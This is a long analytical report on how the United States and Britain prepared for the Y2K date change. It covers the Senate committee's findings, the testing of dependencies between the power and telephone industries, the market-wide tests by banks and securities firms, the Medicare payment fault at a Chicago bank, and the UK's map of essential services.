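In its final report, dated 29 February 2000, the committee found that faults in the United States had so far been minor, local and brief. It called this result "not unexpected" and the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising".

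The first description is a little generous to the committee. It had correctly expected banks, long-distance telephone lines and the national grid to keep working. But it also wrote in February 1999 that some disruptions would occur and might be significant, and in September that Y2K could still be very disruptive. Hospitals, small businesses and emergency call centres had no serious disruption, even though the committee had found many of them unready. Some probably finished their repairs late, and others may have had less to repair than the surveys implied, but the committee's figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

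One of the committee's technical assumptions had been badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. A factory with 10,000 such chips would have 200 to 300 failures at the first rate, while at the second, nine out of ten such factories would have none. The committee gave the lower rate as a reason the United States had few problems. It probably also helps explain why other countries had few, since manufacturers sold the same kinds of chip around the world.

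For the other countries, the committee offered four explanations:

- Outsiders had found it hard to get accurate, current information on other countries' preparations and their dependence on technology. Little was known about how automated their power and telephone systems were.
- Countries did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than the committee had allowed for. Late starters could copy what others had learned, and many simply set their computers' clocks back.
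- Multinational companies repaired their foreign sites and pushed the host countries to prepare.
- Countries that had started too late for repairs relied on contingency plans, which worked better than expected. Many operators switched to manual control or had extra staff ready.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem did not try to measure how much each of these mattered. The official record of faults was also incomplete. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents on the IYCC's website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Still, a long national blackout would have been hard to hide.

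The committee underestimated how ready other countries were because of the late repairs and the multinationals' influence. It also lacked information about automation, which affected its estimate of how much harm an unrepaired system could do. Suppose one power company has 1,000 computerised controllers and has repaired 95% of them, while another has 20 and has repaired none. The first still has 50 faulty controllers and may have no staff who can run the plant without them. The second has 20, and its staff may already do most of the work by hand. A ranking based on repairs would put the second company far behind, although it is in less danger.

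An observer abroad could count unrepaired computers but also could not easily find out whether the staff knew how to work manually without them. Setting back a clock works only where the equipment needs a running clock but not the true date, and its operators are much more likely than a foreign government to know whether that is the case.

Even organisations themselves did not always know what they depended on. Before its Y2K work, the US Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had, and many companies found that their lists of computer equipment were inaccurate or missing. They learned what they depended on by making inventories. The committee had no comparable inventories for foreign power and telephone networks, so it judged those networks mainly by their progress on repairs.

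### No committee in charge of the whole

The committee expected infrastructure protection, especially against deliberate computer attacks, to be the next major challenge, and found Congress poorly organised to oversee it. Fifteen agencies shared the funding and answered to nine congressional committees. Many committees each oversaw a small part of the subject, such as banking, energy or transport, but none had authority over the whole. For instance, a committee responsible for electricity could question power companies about their repairs, but the telephone companies that the power companies relied on might answer to a different committee.

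The special committee could call witnesses from all these industries, but only about Y2K. On the day it disbanded, it urged the Senate to examine whether its own committee structure suited the task.

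## How electricity and telephone companies checked their dependence on each other

Power and telephone companies rely on each other, and by 1998 both industries knew it well. They tested their own equipment in far more detail than the President's Council or the Senate committee could, and found few faults that would have interrupted service. The link between the two industries was much harder to test. The power companies could not prove that the telephones would work, so they practised running the grid without them.

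### How a long power cut could feed on itself

Nobody can store electricity in large quantities, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. In the late 1990s about 200 control centres ran the high-voltage grids of North America, and 136 of them adjusted the output of power stations to match demand. The control centres needed constant readings from power stations and from substations, which change the voltage and disconnect faulty lines. David Swanson of the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of power companies, told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999) that without those readings "we're flying blind". A medium-sized utility might have a couple of hundred measuring units in the field.

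Utilities owned most of the equipment that carried the readings, such as microwave links, radios and optical fibre. They rented the rest, often as dedicated lines from a local telephone company. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that a third of electric power controls relied on public telecommunications.

In a power cut, telephone exchanges run on batteries, then on generators if they have them and can get fuel. Substations also have batteries, which power their controls and communications for several hours. If the utility restores supply within an hour or two, the batteries keep both industries running, and few people notice that the two depend on each other. If restoring supply takes a day, engineers may have to restart the grid without readings from the substations and while telephones are failing.

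The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), a voluntary industry body that set reliability standards for the grids, called telecommunications the electricity industry's most important dependence on another industry. It expected shortages of coal, oil or gas to cause trouble over days or weeks, whereas a control centre loses its readings as soon as a communication line fails.

### What "ready" meant at a power company

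In May 1998 the Energy Department asked NERC to assess the whole industry and to assure the department in writing by July 1999 that companies had tested their critical systems. NERC sent a monthly questionnaire to about 200 organisations that ran power stations and high-voltage lines, and trade associations surveyed about 3,000 local distributors.

By November 1998 about 98% of all these organisations had taken part. NERC's Y2K coordinator intended to "chase after" the other 2%, and NERC planned to publish their names, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1999). The larger organisations reported this average progress:

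| Phase | August 1998 | November 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing equipment that might have the fault | 87% | 96% |
| Assessing it | 65% | 82% |
| Remediation and testing | 28% | 44% |

The industry was slightly behind schedule. To finish remediation and testing by its target of 31 May 1999 at a steady pace, it should have completed 52% of the work by the end of November 1998. NERC wanted every critical system to be ready by 30 June 1999, a month after the target for finishing that work.

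NERC defined "ready" as "suitable for continued use into the Year 2000", so a ready system did not have to handle dates correctly. A relay that protected a power line properly but logged the wrong year could count as ready. Some operators ran power stations with the clocks set back 28 years, so that the days of the week and the leap years still matched. The definition was sensible for maintaining the power supply, but it gave no assurance to anyone who took dated records from those systems.

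On 3 August 1999, NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* reported that more than 99% of the critical elements of the American and Canadian supply systems were ready. Fewer than 3% of critical components had any date fault, and these faults usually caused a nuisance such as a wrong date on a screen. The full report listed 251 organisations as ready, or ready with limited exceptions.

The best evidence for these claims came from tests at power stations. By early 1999 more than a dozen utilities had changed the clocks on over 40 generating units while the units were supplying electricity. None of the fully repaired units shut down because of a date fault. In a few tests of unrepaired equipment, engineers thought a digital control system had locked up in a way that might have stopped the unit. Such systems controlled nearly everything in the most modern power stations, and utilities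 depended on the original vendors to repair them.

GAO was more cautious than NERC. Willemssen reported in April 1999 that GAO had not checked the survey answers, because there were so many and it had limited access to the companies' data. He also drew attention to the stragglers, whom the averages concealed:

- Among the larger organisations, 46% expected to miss the June target, including 16% that did not expect to be ready until the last quarter of 1999.
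- Twenty of the 66 nuclear power plants expected to miss it too.
- About 73% of municipal distributors and 23% of cooperative ones had not reported their status.

The last of these findings is consistent with the 98% participation rate because NERC counted any response to a survey as participation. A town's electricity department could answer some questions while its customers still had no idea when it would be ready.

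GAO suggested that state regulators make each company publish its progress, its expected completion date and a version of its contingency plans. NERC had promised companies that it would never link their names to their answers. But its August list named companies that met its criteria, so customers could at least check whether their own supplier was on it.

NERC let each company decide whether it needed an independent review. NERC staff trusted the companies' answers partly because follow-up interviews had found companies understating their progress. One utility had reported its written plan as "in progress" although the plan filled a two-inch binder and employees used it every day. The interviews are reasonable evidence against exaggeration, but not against honest mistakes. Nuclear plants had more outside scrutiny because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission audited 12 of them and had resident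 inspectors at every site.

GAO's questions also changed some companies' schedules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, had planned to repair five plants, which made up about 26% of its capacity, during maintenance shutdowns in November and December 1999. After GAO pointed out the risk, the authority moved the work at three of the plants to June.

### Where the power companies' tests stopped

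A utility's tests generally ended at its own equipment. NERC concluded that extensive end-to-end tests with telephone companies were not practical. The telephone companies could not offer live circuits for testing and did not have enough staff to run joint tests with every customer. North America also had over 3,200 electricity organisations and over 1,400 telecommunications organisations, or nearly 4.5 million possible pairs. In most pairs, the two organisations had no dealings with each other, but a single large utility might use 40 to 50 telephone companies across several states.

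For the outside lines, the power companies therefore relied mostly on the telephone industry's assurances. NERC wrote that it had "full confidence" in telephone service, but it still planned for losing it. According to Willemssen, the scenario that NERC suggested to planners as "probable" combined the loss of 10% to 15% of generation, the loss of wired voice and data services, and the partial loss of control centres' computer systems. NERC offered these as assumptions for contingency plans and had no data from which to calculate their probability.

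The power companies could easily have coped with the lost generation. North America had about 836,000 megawatts of generating capacity, so losing 15% would have left about 710,000. Demand on previous New Year's Eves had been 40% to 50% of the annual peak, or at most about 367,000 megawatts. The margin was large even allowing for power stations closed for maintenance. But extra power stations could not make up for missing readings, and communications became the highest priority in NERC's contingency planning.

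NERC planned a few joint demonstrations in which substations, power stations and control centres would test their connections with telephone companies. These could reveal faults in widely used equipment, but a utility with 45 telephone suppliers could not learn from them whether each one was ready.

It also advised utilities to choose backup voice systems that shared no failure modes with their main ones. This was the right precaution, but utilities did not find it easy to follow.

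### Two drills with the telephones "lost"

PJM Interconnection, a regional grid operator, tested the idea on 15 and 16 December 1998. It simulated the loss of its voice lines and had operators report their data by satellite telephones that worked like walkie-talkies. The telephones worked, but the drill showed that operators needed to know which screen held the figures, how to describe the direction in which power was flowing and how often to report.

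NERC held its first continent-wide drill on 9 April 1999, with about 200 large utilities. In the drill, AEP, a power company that served seven states, simulated the partial loss of its telephone, microwave and fibre-optic systems (AEP, 1999). Its 35 participants used backup equipment to make about 80 calls to each other and to neighbouring utilities. The grid ran normally throughout.

NERC called the drill a success, but much had gone wrong, which made its list of lessons useful. Donelan (1999), in *Testing backup communication systems between operators*, forwarded the list to a mailing list of internet engineers. Some emergency telephone numbers were wrong, and staff had not been trained on backup systems that had only just arrived. Calls congested the backup channels, so operators needed rules about who should speak first. Some radios did not cover their intended area, some transmissions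 were noisy, and a "small number" of backup systems did not work at all. None of these problems involved a date, so even a perfect search for the Y2K fault would have missed them.

AEP's choice of backups was itself a weakness. It used its own type of radio network, mobile phones and leased telephone lines that were separate from its main system. Telecommunications companies usually own mobile networks and leased lines, so a date fault at those companies could have cut off AEP's main lines and two of its three backups on the same night. At the time of the drill, AEP was still asking its suppliers whether the backup systems were ready.

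The second drill, on 8 and 9 September, was a dress rehearsal for the date change. It involved 15,000 utility employees, 400 to 500 utilities and more than 1,000 substations and power plants, according to NERC figures printed in Kentucky Living's *Passing the Y2K test*. AEP worked through ten mock emergencies with 200 extra staff, and had added satellite telephones to its backups (AEP 1999). In one, its main control room lost all communications, so staff at a backup centre took over and wrote down by hand the readings sent in by power plants and distribution centres. NERC's summary listed no problems, but AEP mentioned minor ones, including some with communications.

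In February Swanson said the planners meant to coordinate the September drill closely with the telephone and gas industries. But AEP's accounts of the two drills name no telephone company among the participants, and NERC's published totals cover only utilities, their staff and their sites. Any telephone companies that did take part had no visible role. The drills tested how power workers cope when telephone lines fail, but not the decisions the two industries would have had to make together, such as which exchanges should get electricity first and which of the utilities' lines the telephone companies should repair first.

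Still, a drill was a good way to address a question that nobody could settle by analysis. A utility that can run for a while without telephones is safer whatever causes them to fail, and it does not need to know how likely that failure is. The main limitation was that the drills were short. AEP's September exercise began on a Wednesday and ended at two the next morning, so it did not show how long people could keep running a grid by hand.

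### Telephone companies tested with their competitors

A long-distance call may start on one company's network, cross a second and end on a third. Telephone companies therefore needed joint tests more urgently than power companies did, and they ran more of them. Engineers did most of these tests in laboratories, where they connected equipment from different companies and moved its clocks forward.

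| Test | When | What it covered | Date faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telco Year 2000 Forum | July–December 1998 | 1,914 test cases on local networks | 6 |
| ATIS, between networks | January–February 1999 | Voice calls between local and long-distance networks | 0 |
| Mobile industry, with ATIS | Finished February 1999 | Over 825 tests of calls to, from and between mobile networks | 0 |
| ATIS, financial data | April 1999 | Data networks used for card payments and settlement | 0 |
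| ATIS, international | August–September 1999 | 465 calls across five date changes | 0 |

The Telco Year 2000 Forum was a group of the largest local telephone companies, which together had about 145 million lines. It tested 82 common products from 21 suppliers in combinations that no single member could have assembled. Verizon's *Telco Year 2000 testing supports continued confidence in the local telecom network* reports that the tests found six date faults, none of which would have interrupted service, and that the products passed after suppliers fixed them all.

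The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions, the industry's standards body, ran tests that connected the networks of companies such as AT&T, Sprint and GTE and simulated the date change, the leap day and the end of 2000, according to RCR Wireless' *Telecom Alliance Finds No Anomalies in Y2K Testing*. The tests also simulated the surge of calls expected at midnight. Computerworld's *Limited global telco test finds no Y2K problems* reported that the only problems in the international test involved call routing and were unrelated to dates.

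The mobile tests found 75 faults, in about one test in eleven, such as emergency calls that the equipment handled incorrectly, but none of the faults involved dates. As with the power drills, working together exposed ordinary defects that the companies might not otherwise have looked for.

The small number of date faults had a good technical explanation. Judith List of Bellcore, a telecommunications research company that helped run the Forum's tests, told the Senate special committee that connecting a call uses little date information. Dates matter more for billing, maintenance and monitoring, so an unrepaired network would probably have carried calls on 1 January and then become less reliable as maintenance errors accumulated. GAO came to a similar conclusion in September 1999.

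GAO also explained why the tests were inconclusive. Nobody could rebuild the whole public network in a laboratory, so companies could test it only in pieces. The tests used repaired equipment, so they provided little evidence about small companies that had not finished their repairs. Foreign networks had weaker checks. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, required tests of voice calls only, and by July its members had tested eight of the 19 types of switch that connect countries' networks.

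The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had asked its advisory council, the Network Reliability and Interoperability Council (NRIC), to bring this evidence together and cover three subjects: the effect of the Y2K fault on the networks, its effect on customers' own equipment, and the general reliability of the networks. By September 1999 NRIC rated the risk to the domestic telephone network as "minimal". *Telephone carriers* (Jackson, 1999) reported that the major carriers, which had more than 98% of the country's lines, had finished over 98% of their Y2K work by 30 June. A project officer at AT&T announced the finding, so the industry was again assessing itself, although the joint tests gave it better grounds for doing so than most industries had.

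Less was known about the 1,271 small telephone companies that had about 1% of the lines. This gap was minor for the telephone industry but could have been more serious for the power industry, because power stations are often far from cities, near their fuel or cooling water, where a small company may provide the only line. NERC had insisted that joint tests include the local companies that leased lines to utilities, as well as the big carriers.

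### What each industry knew about the other

The power industry studied its dependence on telephones more closely than the telephone industry studied its dependence on power. NERC had ranked the dependency, planned for telephone failures and held two drills. Telephone companies mostly treated a power cut as one more emergency for their contingency plans, and the published scope of their joint tests did not include a power cut. When GAO looked at nine major carriers' stock-market filings in May 1999, five gave no date for finishing those plans. Relying on general contingency plans was partly reasonable, since exchanges already had batteries and generators for storms. But a storm usually affects one region, so neighbouring regions can send fuel and crews, whereas Y2K could have cut power in many regions at once.

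Bernie Farrell managed the federal centre that handled telephone emergencies. He was confident about the telephone networks because he had almost daily contact with the companies and knew their plans. But he said in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) that the centre had lacked detailed information about the readiness of the infrastructure that telephones relied on, and had worried that a power grid failure would spread to the telephone network.

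By then NERC's 99% figure had been public for almost five months, but Farrell could not tell from a national percentage which exchanges were at risk. The centre had one backup that did not depend on the telephone network, a set of 312 radio stations across the country standing by to pass emergency messages.

Both industries knew they depended on each other, and the power companies had also worked out which telephone failures would hurt them immediately and which more slowly. A dependency map would also have recorded which telephone company served each substation, which power company served each telephone exchange, and how long the batteries and generators at both ends would last. Individual utilities must have had some of these facts in their contracts and maintenance records, but NERC's surveys measured progress on repairs and did not combine such records into a single map.

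*People and Processes*, a later report on the two industries by the President's advisory committee on telecommunications (NSTAC), found that most attention had still gone to dependencies and concluded that interdependencies were becoming more important.

### Chains that pairs of industries could not see

Checks between two industries also miss any chain of failures that runs through a third, such as gas. Pipeline companies used telecommunications to control their pipelines remotely, and gas-fired power stations made up 19% of American utilities' generating capacity in 1997. A telephone failure could therefore leave a pipeline company unable to control its flow, a power station could then run short of gas, and more telephone exchanges could lose electricity. NERC told utilities to coordinate with telephone companies, gas and oil suppliers and the railways that carried coal. But if each pair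 of industries met separately, the telephone, gas and electricity companies could each write contingency plans that assumed the other two would keep working.

One supplier's failure can also disrupt industries that have no dealings with each other. In April 1998 AT&T's national data network failed for reasons unrelated to Y2K. One bank lost service at over 1,000 cash machine sites, and a retailer had trouble in more than 2,300 stores. The bank could have checked its own dependence on AT&T thoroughly without learning that the shops where its customers might pay by card relied on the same network.

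Nobody was clearly responsible for checking some links. In June 1999, NRIC's testing group told the President's Council that nobody had gathered information on whether internet providers' connections to the main backbone networks would survive the date change. By mid-October this had led to a plan for a test between one large provider and one backbone, according to *Voluntary trial recommended to the FCC* (1999), a message to the mailing list Donelan used. The group had found the gap by asking what the existing tests left out, and a survey of each industry's progress would have missed it.

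The precautions created another dependency. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told the February 1999 hearing that nobody had found a single date fault that could cause a chemical disaster on its own. It was unclear what would happen if a plant's controls and its electricity failed together. Shutting down over the New Year might be prudent for some plants that used a lot of power.

But the power companies planned to run extra generators that night in case some failed. Demand would already be low, so if too many large customers had shut down, the grid would have had more power than it could use, and its voltage and frequency could have risen. NERC therefore wanted customers to keep running anything that would normally run over the holiday. Poje advised chemical plants to tell their power company before they shut down.

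## How banks and markets tested the systems they shared

A power company might rent lines from 40 to 50 telephone companies and had no practical way to test with all of them. Stockbrokers had an easier task. A few central organisations settled the trades between them, so a broker could check its links to most of the market by testing with those organisations. Banks and brokers also had supervisors who could inspect their Y2K work and order them to improve it, a power the President's Council never had over any company.

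The SEC (1999) counted about 8,300 broker-dealers, firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. They could form more than 34 million pairs, but they needed at most about 116,000 connections to the 14 clearing agencies, which work out what firms owe each other and complete the trades. The true number was much lower because many brokers left clearing to another firm. Banks also shared a handful of payment systems run by the Federal Reserve, which described them in testimony to Congress in 1997. One was Fedwire, which transfers money and securities between banks.

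Sharing these systems made testing easier but concentrated the risk. If Fedwire or a large clearing agency had stopped in January 2000, none of the firms that used it could have completed their payments.

### Inspections, ratings and closures

In 1996 federal bank regulators began urging banks to list their main computer systems and start testing the most important ones by the end of 1998. Examiners then visited the banks and graded their efforts as satisfactory, in need of improvement or unsatisfactory. In March 1998 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions, rated just under 22% of them in need of improvement and about 1% unsatisfactory. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that by February 1999 four regulators, including that office, had rated about 95% of the institutions they examined satisfactory and fewer than 1% unsatisfactory.

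A satisfactory grade meant that a bank was managing the work properly, though it might still have had repairs to finish. Koskinen's figure of 99.6% in November 1999 was the share of banks that were ready, so the two percentages measure slightly different things.

Regulators could also punish firms that fell behind. Two regulators issued cease-and-desist orders against Putnam-Greene Financial Corporation for inadequate Y2K preparations. The SEC's staff made 4,402 on-site reviews in 1998, mostly of investment advisers, and cited 136 firms for worrying repair timetables. The SEC took action against eight advisers and nine transfer agents, which record who owns securities, for failing to file required progress reports.

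In 1999 the SEC proposed closing any broker that was not ready by 15 October. That would have left 11 weeks to move the broker's customers to other firms before its faults could affect anyone. NERC, by comparison, could only threaten to name the power companies that ignored its survey.

The public saw little of this because the law kept examination results confidential, although regulators had to publish formal orders. At a hearing in July 1997, Bennett's banking subcommittee asked regulators to consider disclosing how prepared banks were and warned that withholding this information would make panic more likely, but the regulators preferred to keep the existing rules. A hospital could therefore learn that examiners had rated 95% of banks satisfactory, but not how they had rated its own bank.

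### Rehearsing the last trading days of 1999

The Securities Industry Association (SIA), the brokers' trade body, began planning a market-wide test three years in advance, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Securities Industry Passes Y2K Test* (1999). In July 1998, 28 securities firms and 13 exchanges ran a trial. The full test took six weekends in March and April 1999. Almost 400 firms took part, most of them brokers that cleared trades, along with the exchanges, the main clearing bodies and large communications suppliers. The SEC called it the largest test the industry had ever undertaken.

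A simulated trade went through these steps:

1. Every participant set its computers to the same date. The first four weekends covered 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and Monday 3 January 2000, the first trading day of the new year. The fifth simulated 4 January and concentrated on mutual funds, and the sixth simulated 22 January, when some options expired.
2. A broker entered an order from a script. Many scripts required it to trade with an assigned partner, known as a "buddy firm".
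3. The exchange and the clearing bodies processed the trade through to settlement, when the buyer receives the securities and the seller receives the money.
4. The participants compared what had happened with the result that the script predicted.

American share trades then settled after three business days, so a trade on 29 December would settle on 3 January. With the chosen test dates, firms had to carry unsettled trades across the date change, when a system that stored years as two digits was most likely to mishandle a payment.

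Participants failed to obtain 6,868 of the scripts' 259,654 expected results, about 2.6%, mostly because of ordinary problems such as data entry errors. They found only four Y2K errors, which together caused about 50 of the failures (0.02% of all results). In some cases a report printed the year as 1900, according to ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999). None of the four errors occurred on the simulated 3 January, which was encouraging, although firms had already had three weekends to find and repair faults.

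The test gave much stronger evidence than a readiness report because it covered the connections between firms as well as the firms themselves. It cost more than $100 million, an average of over $250,000 per participating firm, which few small telephone companies or rural hospitals could have afforded.

Only large firms and those that cleared trades took part. Smaller brokers tested their data connections separately with the exchanges and clearing bodies. The SEC acknowledged that the industry was too complex and interconnected for any test to find every fault.

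In a smaller test in February 1999, 29 firms found two Y2K problems in a system they shared, the New York Stock Exchange's automated bond-trading system. An error there could have reached all 29 firms, while one at a single broker might have affected only that broker's trades and customers.

A real failure the month before had shown how a shared supplier's mistake could affect many firms. A company that collected data for fund managers still ran part of its database on old software, which read a 9 as the end of a file. When January 1999 arrived, the company sent out tables with that month's figures missing and an incorrect value for the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Some customers heard about the problem only three weeks later. Fund managers whose own systems worked could all have made poor decisions based on the same faulty data.

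### What the international groups published

American firms also depended on foreign banks and markets that the SEC could not inspect. Two organisations tried to fill this gap. In April 1998, four international committees of banking, insurance, securities and payment-system authorities formed the Joint Year 2000 Council, chaired by Roger Ferguson of the Federal Reserve. Private firms had formed the Global 2000 Coordinating Group a month earlier, and by January 1999 it had participants from 244 institutions and associations in 53 countries.

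The Joint Council gave supervisors guidance on testing and contingency plans. According to BIS's *Joint Year 2000 Council* (1998), it also wanted every payment system, clearing house and exchange to publish details of its preparations and tests. Many of them completed questionnaires about their own systems, which the Council posted on its website. Global 2000 offered firms a similar self-assessment form, but by January 1999 only nine had posted their answers.

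The Joint Council and Global 2000 both recognised that banks need electricity and telephones, but they published little about whether particular suppliers were ready. Computerworld's *Keeping tabs year 2000 globally* reported that the Joint Council's website would list contacts at each country's major utilities, so that banks would know whom to ask. Howard Rubin, who had scored countries' repairs, doubted that companies would risk using such an open site. Global 2000 called on governments to disclose more about the industries that finance relied on. James Devlin of Citigroup, who was Global 2000's liaison with American banks, said that utilities and transport systems generally had little information on where they stood.

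Individual firms knew more about their own dependencies. GAO's *Year 2000* (1999) describes one large financial firm with over 15,000 business relationships worldwide. The firm judged 4,000 of them critical and about 450 most critical. Around 200 of those 450 were with suppliers of information technology and infrastructure services. The firm then sent teams to visit the most important organisations. Its work was close to a dependency map for one firm. If other large firms had made similar lists, somebody could have compared them to find the suppliers many firms shared, but neither international group published such a comparison.

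Global 2000 had planned to publish its research on how well prepared each country was. It dropped that plan after a meeting in London, because so many countries were behind and investors might pull their money out, according to American Banker's *Y2K Survey Raises Fears About Poor Countries*. Instead, it planned to give the results to the United Nations, officials in each country and members of its steering committee.

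There was a case for secrecy because money leaving a country could do as much damage as the Y2K fault, and the available country rankings were so unreliable that investors might have pulled money out of the wrong countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that worries about emerging economies did briefly affect markets in the third quarter of 1999. But the group had originally wanted to publish to push slow countries into action. By keeping its work secret, it gave up that pressure and left ordinary investors and smaller banks knowing less than the firms on its steering committee.

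SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment messages, also kept its customers' test results private. It made testing compulsory, with a deadline of 31 July 1999. In January only 23% of its customers had connected to the test system and 2% had confirmed that they had completed the tests. Outsiders could see that most banks had not finished, but not which ones. SWIFT gave monthly figures on testing activity to national user groups, and Belgium's central bank sent the Joint Council quarterly summaries of SWIFT's programme.

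### Cash for a fear that every bank shared

A bank keeps only a small part of its customers' deposits as banknotes. If many customers expect cash machines to fail and withdraw money in the same week, a bank can run out of notes even though all its computers work. The same fear could have sent customers to every bank at once, causing a common-mode failure with public behaviour as the shared cause.

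The Federal Reserve estimated that the average household would withdraw $500. Across roughly 100 million households, that came to about $50 billion. The Federal Reserve planned to increase the currency in circulation and in its vaults by about 14% by the end of 1999.

Keeping extra banknotes ready was a good precaution because they would be equally useful whether systems failed or customers only feared that they would.

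Large-scale panic did not follow. The International Y2K Cooperation Center knew of at least one bank that ran out of cash and closed for a day. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that a rural bank in the Philippines declared a holiday to limit massive withdrawals, and this may have been the same bank. Banker & Tradesman's *Federal Reserve Reports Just One Year 2000 Glitch* reported that some US banks chose to keep their leftover notes for later use.

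It is hard to tell whether the calm came more from the extra cash or from reassuring statements. The Senate committee credited Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, with discouraging people from hoarding goods and selling investments. Statements like his could reduce the risk they described, which gave officials a reason to sound confident. Readers therefore had to judge whether an official was reporting evidence or trying to prevent a run on the banks.

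### The faults that reached customers

The main markets and payment systems worked in January 2000. The most widespread financial fault occurred at more than 7,000 small merchants and mail-order firms, where an old version of their card-processing software charged customers more than once. Card companies counted over 470,000 duplicate transactions. The vendor said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need to upgrade.

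This was a common-mode failure, like the one in Britain's card terminals. A warning from the vendor had not got the merchants to upgrade. But they all relied on a shared payment system, and the card companies used it to enforce the repair by refusing to settle merchants' sales until they upgraded. By 19 January over 5,800 had done so, Willemssen told Congress.

On 3 January the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago could not pass on about $700,000 in tax payments to the Treasury, because its telephone payment service failed to connect properly with the Treasury's system. Willemssen said the fault involved 68 banks. The Chicago bank processed about $5 billion in tax payments that day and sent the delayed payments the next day.

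### One bank between Medicare and the hospitals

Another fault in Chicago that Monday delayed payments to hospitals in other parts of the country. Medicare relied on private insurers, called contractors, to process claims from hospitals and doctors. A contractor sent its approved payments to a bank, which drew the money from the Treasury and paid it into the contractor's account. According to American Banker's *More Trouble*, 20 banks did this work. One was Highland Community Bank, a small Chicago bank with $252 million in assets that had worked with Medicare since 1978.

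On 3 January Highland found that its computers would not accept the contractors' electronic payment files. The contractors sent the files on diskettes by courier until the bank repaired its communications software on 6 January. The fault delayed at least $50 million in payments to hospitals, nursing homes and similar providers by a day, but Medicare still paid them within its legal time limit.

On the day the bank found the fault, the US health department announced that Medicare's payment systems, including its contractors' systems, were "operating normally" (HHS 2000). This was a fair description of the systems it covered, but those did not include the bank's, which hospitals also needed in order to be paid.

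The Senate committee's final report lists the failure twice. The health care section describes a one-day delay to $50 million in Medicare payments, caused by an unnamed bank. The government section describes a fault at "Highland Bank of Chicago" that disrupted payment files for a Medicare contractor in California, Oregon, Arizona and New York.

The two entries almost certainly describe the same event. Willemssen's account of the $50 million delay does not name the bank either, but it mentions six contractors, the diskettes and the repair on 6 January. California Healthline's *MEDICARE* names Highland, describes the same use of diskettes and lists eight affected states, including all four in the committee's second entry. *Over the main Y2K hurdle*, an article for clinicians, also describes a fault at a Chicago-area bank that affected at least eight states and was repaired on 6 January.

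The committee had compiled its list from news reports and other sources and could not verify every item. Anyone who counted the entries would have counted this failure twice. The mistake would have been easier to spot if both entries had named the bank. Duplicates are similarly hard to spot in any list of incidents that records who suffered a failure but not which supplier caused it.

### Whether a test would have found the fault

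Medicare's managers already knew they depended on banks. GAO's *Medicare Computer Systems* (1998) urged the Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which ran Medicare, to test the claims process from end to end with its outside partners. HCFA later said it had identified all of its roughly 200,000 data exchanges and signed agreements with the most important partners. It tested its own systems and its contractors' systems, and gave the banks data for their tests.

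HCFA (1999) told Congress that it was responsible for the data connections with banks but had no authority to repair a partner's systems. Bank supervisors did have authority over Highland. State and federal examiners had checked its computers at least twice and rated its Y2K compliance satisfactory, but that rating did not mean they had sent a Medicare payment file through the bank with its computers' clocks set to January 2000. In December 1999 federal regulators ordered the bank to correct its financial records, which were in such poor condition that regulators could not tell whether it was solvent.

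Whether such a test would have worked depends on the cause. Willemssen described the problem as a Y2K error in the communications software. If he was right, testing the bank's actual software with the clock set to 3 January would very probably have revealed it. An Illinois banking official suggested that the software's licence might instead have expired at midnight on 31 December, which would also have stopped it from receiving files. A test with the clock set forward could have caught that too, but only on a copy with the same licence.

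HCFA's test data could easily have missed the fault in either case. Suppose that in October 1999 the bank had loaded a file of payments dated January 2000. Its computers might have read every date correctly, because the software still worked and its licence was still valid. The SIA avoided this weakness by having all its participants change their clocks and trade with each other.

Even a successful test between one contractor and Highland would not have shown HCFA that six contractors sent their payments through the bank. HCFA's list of 200,000 exchanges could have shown this if it recorded the bank in each exchange and somebody had sorted it by bank. Financial supervisors' supplier registers now make this kind of search possible.

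## The United Kingdom's map of essential services

The British government tried to record the whole country's dependencies in one place, whereas American power companies, banks and Medicare officials each traced their own. In March 1998 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments, hired the consultants Ernst & Young to map essential services and the connections between them. According to the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999), the consultants identified 58 high-level processes and around 1,000 lower-level ones, in 25 sectors.

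Unlike the United States, the United Kingdom had an explicit national map of how its essential services depended on each other. The map gave inspectors a list of what to check before the date change, but there is little sign that officials used it afterwards.

### Processes instead of companies

Ministers had agreed in January 1998 that they needed a systematic analysis of how the processes behind daily life depended on each other. Ernst & Young mapped processes, such as "Provide Electricity" or "Transmit Monies", rather than organisations, because several organisations can deliver one service. Seven organisations, for instance, delivered criminal justice in England and Wales. The consultants also described what might happen if a process failed. *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), a UK Government review of the Y2K programme, claims that nobody anywhere had done this before.

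With so many processes, the consultants had to judge which dependencies mattered. They worked quickly. According to Hansard (1998), the official record of debates, Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of Y2K, told Parliament that the government had published the map on 10 September 1998. The government's later review gives the date as July. Either way, organisations had more than 15 months to use the map before 2000, and anyone could read it on the internet.

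The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits the government for Parliament, used food to show that some dependencies are easy to overlook. A shop can sell frozen peas only if a factory has processed and packed them, lorries have fuel to deliver them and the shop has electricity for its freezers. Food from abroad also relied on the port of Rotterdam, the motorways of northern Europe and the Channel Tunnel. The map divided the food industry's own work into five processes, but a food shop's needs extended into other sectors:

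| What the shop needs | Process on the map | Body responsible for having it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Processed food | Process Food | Essential Foods and Groceries Steering Group |
| Fuel for delivery lorries | Supply Transport Fuel | Department of Trade and Industry |
| Electricity for freezers | Provide Electricity | Office of Gas and Electricity Markets |
| Imports through the Channel Tunnel | Maintain Channel Rail Infrastructure | Intergovernmental Commission |

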